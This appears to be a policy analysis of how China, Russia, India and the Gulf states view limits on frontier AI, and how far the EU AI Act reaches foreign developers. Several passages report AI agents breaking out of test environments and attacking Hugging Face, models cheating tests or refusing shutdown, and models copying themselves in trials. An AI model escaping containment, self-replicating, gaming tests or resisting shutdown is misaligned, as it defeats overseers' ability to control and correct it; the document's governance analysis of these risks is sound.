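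The most alarming language appeared in a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. The author, identified only as Qing Yuan, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The author added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished that part on 27 November, so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

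| Statement | What it added | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control | Guidance from a standards committee |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first | Guidance from the same committee |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | China's top leader |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Cases of models that cheated in tests or refused to shut down | Guidance from the same committee |
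| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion might threaten human survival | The Party's theory journal, but no named official |

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects his and other reactions. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The warning is also only one sentence long, and the author does not call for slowing AI development. The proposed remedies are better safety technology, firm red lines, room for companies to experiment, help for poorer countries, and cooperation that begins with uncontroversial subjects.

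Other writers in the Party's journals are calmer. In June, Yang Jianlei argued in *Qiushi*'s sister journal, *Hongqi Wengao*, that AI is a tool with no consciousness of its own, and that misconceptions such as panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. The editors of these journals evidently allow some disagreement, which is a reason not to treat one sentence in November as a decision by the leadership.

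### How much danger, and from what?

None of these statements includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. In the earlier worked example of two racing states, a government that fully trusted its rival would hold back only if it put the risk from racing alone at 10% or more. A committee that "cannot rule out" a disaster might have in mind a risk below that threshold, such as 1%, or above it, such as 30%.

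A July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, comes closest to putting a number on the risk. In it, Zhong Yan cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong also cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who consider the risk real, but insists that refusing to develop AI is not the answer and that governments should speed up regulation while development continues.

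Chinese officials also count American policy among the dangers of AI. In Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, Wang Lihong of the CAC lists five challenges. One is the difficulty of controlling frontier models, some of which have broken out of test environments. Another is "technological hegemony", which includes export controls and, in Wang's view, misleading test reports that discredit other countries' models. According to OhmyNews, the third framework also classes supply cuts caused by foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent to AI.

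The security minister, Chen Yixin, lists different risks. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」* summarises them as threats to political security, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopoly, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. The six do not include loss of control. Chen's ministry would probably have a say over any inspection of Chinese laboratories, so the CAC's view of the danger may not be enough to secure an agreement. Because the list includes foreign technological monopoly, American negotiators who proposed talks on AI safety should also expect their Chinese counterparts to raise chips as a safety issue.

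### Restraint at home

The Chinese government has already held back its AI industry once, even though its companies were behind their US competitors. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023. The CAC published draft rules for such services in April and final rules in July, which took effect on 15 August. Baidu and several competitors opened their chatbots to the general public only at the end of that month, nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

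The delay is good evidence that the state can make many companies wait at once, which it would have to do under a treaty. It is weaker evidence that China would accept limits meant to prevent loss of control. The rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and censorship was a large part of their purpose. They also exempt research and development on systems that a company does not offer to the public, so Baidu could train larger models throughout the wait. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar exemption.

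Newer policy deals more directly with control. In May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, the CAC and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse an agent's improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. Under the more detailed September framework, an agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running. OhmyNews compares these controls to the way an employer hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

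How binding these controls become depends on what officials do next. China has already issued a standard on agents' identities, but its GB/Z prefix marks it as guidance. Companies would have to follow a mandatory national standard, which would have the prefix GB alone. A mandatory standard on agent safety would be more useful for a treaty than another framework, since foreign governments could ask for evidence that Beijing enforced it.

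China has no general AI law. The State Council planned to submit a draft in 2023 and again in 2024, but in its 2025 plan it mentioned only legislative work on AI's healthy development. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring. In August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, which suggests that a law is still some way off.

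Officials are careful to leave companies some freedom. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a combination of companies' own assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. An official at a state research institute adds that China uses supervised trials to let innovators make and correct mistakes.

China's willingness to accept limits would face a harder test if a Chinese company built a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* suggests that Beijing might let the company release the model with little interference, give access first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it secret inside laboratories and government. All three responses concern who may use the model once it has been built, and even a government alarmed enough to keep it secret might want to use it.

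### What China has offered other countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has collected Chinese statements in favour of cooperation on AI in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Seven of the twelve entries quote officials or describe commitments by the Chinese government, and the other five concern scholars or the safety institute that some of them lead. MIRI campaigns for a treaty against superintelligence, so it has a reason to present China as a willing partner.

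Chinese officials have consistently expressed support for international rules. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and Premier Li Qiang called that July for a global framework as soon as possible. In 2023 the foreign ministry supported talks on a new international institution under the United Nations. The most suggestive statement came from China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". A pause would require that ability, but Zhang did not propose using it.

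None of the officials in the collection supports a pause on training or a ban on superintelligence. The only specific restriction they accept is human control over nuclear weapons, which Xi and President Biden agreed to in November 2024. MIRI's extracts from Xi's July speech leave out his first point, about openness and innovation, which makes the speech sound more cautious than it was.

Support for stronger limits comes from scientists. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Yao and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio,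 Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned of an irreversible loss of human control.

Chinese researchers have tested some of these fears. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively when given suitable tools. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, observed in his newsletter *Import AI 398* that Chinese scientists worry about self-replication as Western ones do. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Logogram found three scientists' comments broadly reasonable but sometimes vague.

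Yi, Yao and Xue are close to the government. They help lead China's AI safety institute, and in January 2026 *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published a conversation with Yi about superintelligence. Their warnings may have helped get loss of control included in the official frameworks. But they are advisers and cannot commit the government to anything. Yi's signature on the 2023 letter should not count as evidence that Xi would accept a pause, any more than an American scientist's signature shows that Trump would.

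Chinese scholars also disagree about what an agreement should look like. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think it is a mistake to model AI governance on nuclear controls. They argue that the two technologies differ in their properties and effects, and that a Cold War comparison ignores every country except the United States and China.

Much of what China offers abroad would spread AI instead of limiting it. Global Times' *Make AI governance a new ‘intersection’ for global cooperation* highlights a 2024 UN resolution, which China proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored, on helping countries build their AI capabilities. In 2026 China also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China prefers to work through the UN, which the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said should play the main role in governing AI, in ETV Bharat's *China Backs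 Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But China did not sign the national leaders' call for binding safety measures that month.

General statements like these are easy to make, so they are only weak evidence that China would accept limits. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that China would accept a binding limit on development, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a willing China would be 90% likely to make such statements and an unwilling one 60% likely, the statements multiply the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability to about 27%. It would be stronger evidence if Beijing stopped a large training run because of safety fears. A willing government might be ten times as likely to do this as an unwilling one, in which case the probability would rise from 20% to about 71%. No such case is publicly known.

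### Laboratories that want AI to improve itself

Chinese companies are meanwhile working towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. This is one of the developments that Amodei most fears. SCMP's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* reported in June 2026 that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

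Companies do not set Chinese policy, but state plans also favour ambitious research. Johnson (2025) finds goals linked to artificial general intelligence in the AI Plus policy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* adds that the current Five-Year Plan treats general intelligence as separate from large general-purpose models, so officials probably mean more than a versatile chatbot. This evidence weakens Di's contrast between a practical China and an America pursuing a godlike machine. Johnson sees frontier research and practical uses as parts of one policy, each meant to help the other.

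The Chinese idea of self-improvement may still differ from the American one. ChinaTalk describes a vision in which AI reaches human-level intelligence by acting in the physical world, for instance through robots, rather than through sudden, rapid improvement in software. Shortages of compute encourage this approach. If it prevails, progress might be slower and easier to observe, but a treaty that restricted only automated software research would leave part of the work unrestricted.

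jacquesthibs has the impression that people in Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. They might therefore give up superintelligence readily but see little reason to admit inspectors or restrict research to prevent it. A limit on self-improving AI would meet more resistance, since it would interfere with work already under way.

### Which limits are more likely?

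The evidence from China best supports an agreement to share information about accidents and software flaws. The *Qiushi* essay says that differences between countries' rules for reporting flaws delayed the response when faults in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. Common rules would address that concern without slowing research. Even so, the author would begin with easier subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

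Shared controls on AI agents are also plausible. China already tells developers to make sure they can interrupt agents and to keep people in charge of important decisions, so it would give up little by making the same commitments internationally. Xi has personally agreed to human control of nuclear weapons, and in November Trump said that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails for AI.

An agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach but is achievable, because China has already made companies wait for approval. Beijing would probably insist that each country examine its own companies' models. The *Qiushi* essay defends every state's right to choose its own way of governing AI and rejects a single regulatory template. Under such an agreement, American officials would have to trust Chinese test results or find an independent way to check them.

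No official Chinese statement supports a pause on training, a ceiling on compute or a ban on superintelligence. Zhong's commentary is evidence against Chinese support for a general halt to AI development, but it does not address a ban limited to superintelligence. The United States has never proposed such a ban to China, so Chinese officials have not had to accept or reject one. Their response to a serious American proposal would be better evidence of their position than more speeches.

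## What would Russia, India, the Gulf states and other countries do?

Russia, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia trail far behind the United States and China in training AI models, but they have different reasons to accept or refuse a limit. Russia distrusts rules that Western countries write. India wants AI for its economy and sees a pause in frontier training as a matter for other countries. The Gulf states are building data centres for American companies, and those data centres would be worth less if frontier training stopped.

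### Russia

Russia's main chatbots are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and Alice AI, from the search company Yandex. Russia's known hardware is modest. Yandex's Chervonenkis, a leading Russian supercomputer when it entered the world rankings in 2021, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, which would take about 19 months to perform 10^25 operations at 40% of their peak speed. Russian companies have probably obtained more chips since, despite Western sanctions. But Putin said in November 2026 that the most advanced models require "huge new investments" and may not pay off, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

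Putin has rejected a halt to AI research but not all limits on AI. On 1 October 2026 he discussed whether to slow the research so that people keep control of it, and said history showed that nobody could stop technical progress. He was more interested in military uses, according to the Russian broadcaster Channel Five. He recalled Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly doubted a warning of American missiles, and said any algorithm would have treated the warning as grounds for a counterstrike. He called for international talks on limiting the harshest forms of warfare. In November he proposed deciding which steps AI agents may not take without human control, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

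Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, went a little further in September. The news channel Moskva 24 reported that he thought fears of losing control of AI were justified and wanted states to agree on common principles for regulating it.

Russian officials openly distrust Western-led rules. According to the business agency Prime, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov told a state news agency in October that Russia opposed "technological colonialism" and unilateral restrictions and wanted equal access to technology. Putin has warned that Russia must not again let somebody press a "button" that stops its systems working.

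He also insists that Russia set its own requirements for the safety and behaviour of its models. Under a law he signed in July, a large model can gain "sovereign" or "national" status if it complies with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". Laboratories approved by the digital ministry may check compliance. Russia is building a way to inspect models, but foreign governments would not trust it to detect dangerous capabilities.

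Russian officials do not cite a wish to keep military AI unrestricted as a reason to refuse limits, but Russia's voting record suggests that motive. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to ask the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. Russia and India voted against, while China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia abstained. A government that opposes even collecting views would probably resist inspections of its military computers.

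Russia would lose little for now from a ban on superintelligence, and the ban would stop the United States from moving further ahead. Putin may also care less about leading in AI than he once did. In 2017 he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but TASS's *IN BRIEF* quotes him in November 2026 as saying that the latest AI does not guarantee technological superiority. He has reasons to say this because Russia is behind, but if he believes it, he has less reason to race. Russia might accept a limit that it helped write at the UN and that exempted its armed forces, though that exemption would be a large loophole.

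### India

On 21 September 2026, unnamed officials at India's IT ministry said India had no reason to pause its research, because it was not at the frontier. "The issue is coming up with frontier models," they said, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They were refusing to slow India's own work, which is different from opposing a limit on American and Chinese frontier training.

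A limit set high enough would hardly affect India's public AI programme. Kumari, in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, reports that the government has chosen 20 model projects to support, including one with 105 billion parameters by the company Sarvam. By July it had also allocated 9.3 million hours of chip time. Even if every hour were on a chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total would be

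9.3 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25.

That is barely enough for one model of the size the Sanders-Casar bill would restrict. Under a ceiling of 10^26, the whole programme could still grow several times over.

International limits on AI would hurt India mainly as a customer. Ravi Venkatesan, who runs an Indian research institute, notes in CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* that India imports its frontier AI. He argues that if India restrained itself, foreign companies would still sell AI there and Indian firms would miss the gains. That objection does not apply to a limit that also binds foreign companies. Under such a limit, India would go without better imported models but could keep spreading existing ones through farming, medicine and public services.

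India says it wants help to catch up. At a UN meeting in July, the junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh said that countries of the Global South could participate meaningfully in governing AI only if "glaring capacity gaps" were closed first (Business Standard's *India calls for inclusive, responsible AI governance at UN Global Dialogue*). Such remarks, and India's refusal to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only five states keep nuclear weapons, suggest that India would also object to a frontier limit as unequal, though Singh did not say so. Like China, India would probably prefer a single ceiling to a rule that let each country grow from its present level.

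Some Indians want their government to lead on limiting AI. The columnist Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, urges it to propose a temporary pause that outsiders could verify, provided it does not preserve the American and Chinese lead. Official policy is unsettled. The IT minister promised a consultation paper on AI within a month of 8 October, but in early December the ministry was citing developments in advanced models to explain its delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Incident reporting would be the easiest limit for India to accept, since the country already requires reports of AI-related cyber incidents and is tightening the rules.

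### The Gulf states

The UAE and Saudi Arabia train some models of their own, such as Abu Dhabi's open-weight Falcon series, but they matter more as hosts for data centers. In May 2025, Trump and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 agreed to build the first gigawatt for OpenAI and its partners, starting with 200 megawatts. That November, the US government allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 can sustain roughly 10^15 operations a second, so either company could use its full allowance to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

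Both governments have signed mild statements on AI safety, and the UAE joined the Children First Declaration, but neither has taken a prominent public position on a pause or ban. Their likely motive is to protect their investments, though this is an inference from what they have bought. They want an income that will outlast oil, and Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX also owns stakes in American AI companies. A lasting limit on training would reduce the value of both the data centres and the shares. The loss would be smaller if companies could still use the data centres to run existing models for customers.

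The Gulf states also depend on American chips, and Washington can refuse further export licences. They would probably join a limit if the United States did, but if it stayed out, they would have strong commercial reasons to keep hosting American companies. They are therefore unlikely to decide independently whether to join, although they could ask for compensation.

### Where could developers go?

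A state that trains no leading models can still weaken a limit. It can host foreign data centres, let people run and modify open-weight models, or welcome developers who leave a country with a ban. The number of chips a training run needs is

chips = C / (s × t),

where C is the number of operations, s the operations each chip sustains per second and t the length of the run in seconds. The table assumes GB300-class chips, runs of 90 days, and 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

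| Activity | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of an open-weight model with a trillion parameters | 4 | 8 kilowatts |
| Train a model with 10^25 operations | 1,300 | 2.6 megawatts |
| Train a model with 10^26 operations | 13,000 | 26 megawatts |
| Train a model with 10^27 operations | 130,000 | 260 megawatts |

Almost any state and many companies can run an open-weight model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of four such chips. A limit on large training runs would not stop them from doing so. Somebody with a few thousand chips could run many copies or train the model further for a harmful purpose, but would not get far beyond the frontier.

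A developer fleeing a ban would need a much better-equipped host. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would require about 64,000 of these chips running for 90 days. AI companies also need chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work besides final training runs. A developer that wanted to continue frontier research would therefore need well over 100,000 chips and engineers willing to move.

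Russia would have trouble supplying that many chips, even if it welcomed the developers. India has the engineers but would have to import the chips. The United Arab Emirates is the most plausible refuge among these countries, since the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus could power about 100,000 chips. Malaysia, where Chinese companies use large data centres, would also matter.

Countries that adopt a limit could make it difficult to move AI development elsewhere. They could refuse to export chips, or license them only to hosts that accept the same rules. The United States could also restrict what its citizens do abroad. Since 2022 it has required Americans to get a licence before they help China make advanced chips. Neither measure would stop the use of chips already in host countries, which can run for years. The main host countries should therefore join a development limit by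 the time it takes effect, even if they build no frontier models themselves.

### What the international forums have discussed

| Forum | Support | Opposition or absence | Limits on frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | The United States, China, India and the Gulf states have all signed statements | Russia was not invited to the first; the United States and Britain refused the Paris statement | Seoul discussed risk thresholds; none adopted |
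| UN panel and Dialogue | Russia, China, India and most other states | The United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members | None adopted |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and 25 others | The United States is not a member | None among its published aims |

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, India, China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia joined the United States and others in acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to a limit on development, when 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia signed, but China did not. Governments were supposed to take proposals to the Paris summit in February 2025, but that summit emphasised economic opportunity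 and adopted no thresholds.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration about spreading AI's benefits and making it trustworthy, but it set no limit on frontier training. Russia welcomed the wider participation. In TASS's *Russia welcomes launch of Global Dialogue on AI governance*, Alimov praises the New Delhi summit and contrasts open UN talks with earlier "semi-closed meetings of a narrow group of states and their monopolies".

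In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, without a vote. Both deal only with non-military AI, and the panel can supply governments with evidence but cannot impose rules. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States objected that the UN was overreaching. The panel, which Bengio and Ressa lead, warned in its preliminary report that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

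The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to EIN Presswire, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions made beforehand, while most other groups put safety first. China's representative, Jia Guide, also stressed capacity-building and said countries should be free to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to Xinhua's Russian-language service. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

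China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. The Arabic news site Arab48 counts 10 African and 12 Asian founders, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Press reports do not name India, the UAE or Saudi Arabia as founders, but they do not name every Asian founder. The organisation is outside the UN system, although its agreement promises to uphold the UN Charter and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Its stated aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair and to promote the technology's "healthy and orderly development" (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

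China has given developing countries a practical reason to work with it. The day after the signing, Xi promised them 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Supporters of a limit could make a similar offer, such as cheap access to existing models or help with data centres for permitted uses. Without such an offer, many governments would gain little from a treaty except protection from a danger that worries them less than their lack of AI.

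## What power does the European Union have over AI built elsewhere?

The European Union can investigate and fine any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model to Europeans, wherever the company is based, and can require it to withdraw the model from the European market. The EU has much less power over how companies build their models. A company that trains a model outside Europe, and either uses it internally or sells it only outside Europe, is largely outside the scope of the EU's AI Act.

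### Which models the Act covers

The *EU AI Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many other products. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A chess program trained with ten times that much compute would not count, because it can do only one thing. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean.

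The Act applies stricter rules to models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers specific to the most capable models that could cause widespread harm in the EU. It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the Sanders-Casar bill. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about fifty times that many. The EU kept the threshold in its 2026 amendments, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and this power will matter more as smaller models become more capable.

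A company can contest the label by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards. It must comply with the stricter rules while the Commission considers its case.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The Commission may therefore hear about a large run before it starts, which is the kind of notice a treaty on training would need. But the duty applies only to companies that supply the European market.

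### What a company must document, test and report

The table gives the main duties in Articles 53 and 55, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains in plainer language.

| Duty | Every general-purpose model | Added for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Records of training and testing for regulators; guidance for companies that build on the model; a public summary of the training content | Notice to the Commission |
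| Test | None specified | Evaluations by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Manage risk | A policy for complying with copyright law | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from development; protect the model and its hardware from attack |
| Report | None specified | Serious incidents, without undue delay |

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the records and the guidance unless the model has systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers Europeans an open-weight model above the threshold must therefore meet every obligation in the table.

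The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. An agent's escape from a test might not qualify if it caused no such harm, although regulators would want to know about it.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

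The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has three main powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as steps that increase in severity:

1. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts.
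3. Under Article 93, it can require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A company can also offer to change its behaviour, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. For example, a developer under investigation might promise to isolate its test environments better.

A company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or ignores a required measure faces a fine of up to

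max(3% of annual worldwide turnover, €15 million).

The percentage sets the maximum fine for companies with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts that maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission must give a company a hearing before fining it, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Why a foreign company is bound

The Act applies to suppliers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". It applies when a company places its model on the EU market, which means making it available there in the course of business, including as a free chatbot or a download. European product law has long worked this way. A Korean carmaker must meet European safety rules for the cars it sells in Europe, but not for those it sells in Korea.

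A developer can fall under the AI Act even if its model reaches Europe only through another company. Suppose an American company supplies its model to an app maker in Canada, which then launches the app in France. The European Commission treats the American company as the model's provider. The American company can legally avoid this by clearly excluding Europe from its terms, in which case the responsibility passes to the app maker.

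Most foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's documents for ten years. This gives the Commission somebody to question. The Commission would still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets, such as a Chinese developer that gives its model away.

### What is exempt

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells a model to both the public and an army, the Act still covers its civilian uses. Neither the Act nor the Council of Europe's AI convention would cover a system that a defence ministry commissioned only for itself.

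The research exemptions matter more for a limit on frontier AI. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Yet Article 55 requires companies to manage risks that come from development, and the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning when its main training run starts.

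The two sets of provisions are consistent if the duties depend on a later sale. A company would then have to manage a powerful model's risks during training only if it later sold the model in Europe. Recital 97, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, supports this reading by saying that the obligations should apply once a model is on the market.

Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts models that companies use only internally, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a company could keep a much more capable model to itself indefinitely, for instance to design the next one.

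Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act could still reach many of these uses. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. He finds wording in Article 2 that could apply when a company uses an internal system at its Dublin office, or runs the system in California and sends the results to European staff. But the argument depends on some connection to Europe, and the Act's exemption for scientific research might still exempt a system that only does AI research. A company could avoid most of the uncertainty by keeping the system and its results away from its European offices. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, explicitly covers internal use.

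### The agents that left their test environments

The Commission's first important inquiries concern the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

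In October the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models' use. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act does not apply, because the models were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not cover testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

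This is a strained reading of the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. The research exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather data, so a company could answer that its agent's escape was an accident rather than a test.

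Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another argument from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is more promising for the Commission, because its guidelines treat everything a company develops from one main training run as the same model. If the agents ran on a version of a model already on sale in Europe, the duty to manage that model's risks would plausibly have covered the tests, but if they ran on a new, unreleased model, the research exemption would be a much better defence. The companies' lawyers could also point out that the incidents were disclosed before 2 August, when the power to fine began.

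On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU.

If the Commission wins, companies that sell frontier models in Europe will probably have a legal duty to contain their test environments, wherever they run the tests. Even then, a company could keep training larger models as long as it contained them properly.

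### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act's wording on systemic risk is general, so independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice that turns it into specific measures. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories that August.

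A company that refuses the Code must still obey the Act. It has to show compliance by other means and should expect closer scrutiny, while signatories may receive lower fines (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025)). Meta therefore has the same legal duties as Google, even though it rejected the Code.

Of the EU's rules, the Code comes closest to limiting AI development. Pistillo notes that signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also consider whether the model could automate AI research. Read strictly, the promise means that a company should stop a training run if the risk becomes too high. But each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk and makes the first judgement about whether its model meets it, and the Code doesn't cap compute or capabilities.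 The promise could support an investigation of a reckless developer, but it would not slow a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe.

### Would European rules spread?

European rules often change products in countries that never adopted them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. For example, after the EU required a common charging port, Apple put one on its new iPhones worldwide in 2023, because making two versions of the phone was not worth the trouble.

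Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels effect. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away. Companies must also find it impractical to follow one standard in Europe and another elsewhere, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

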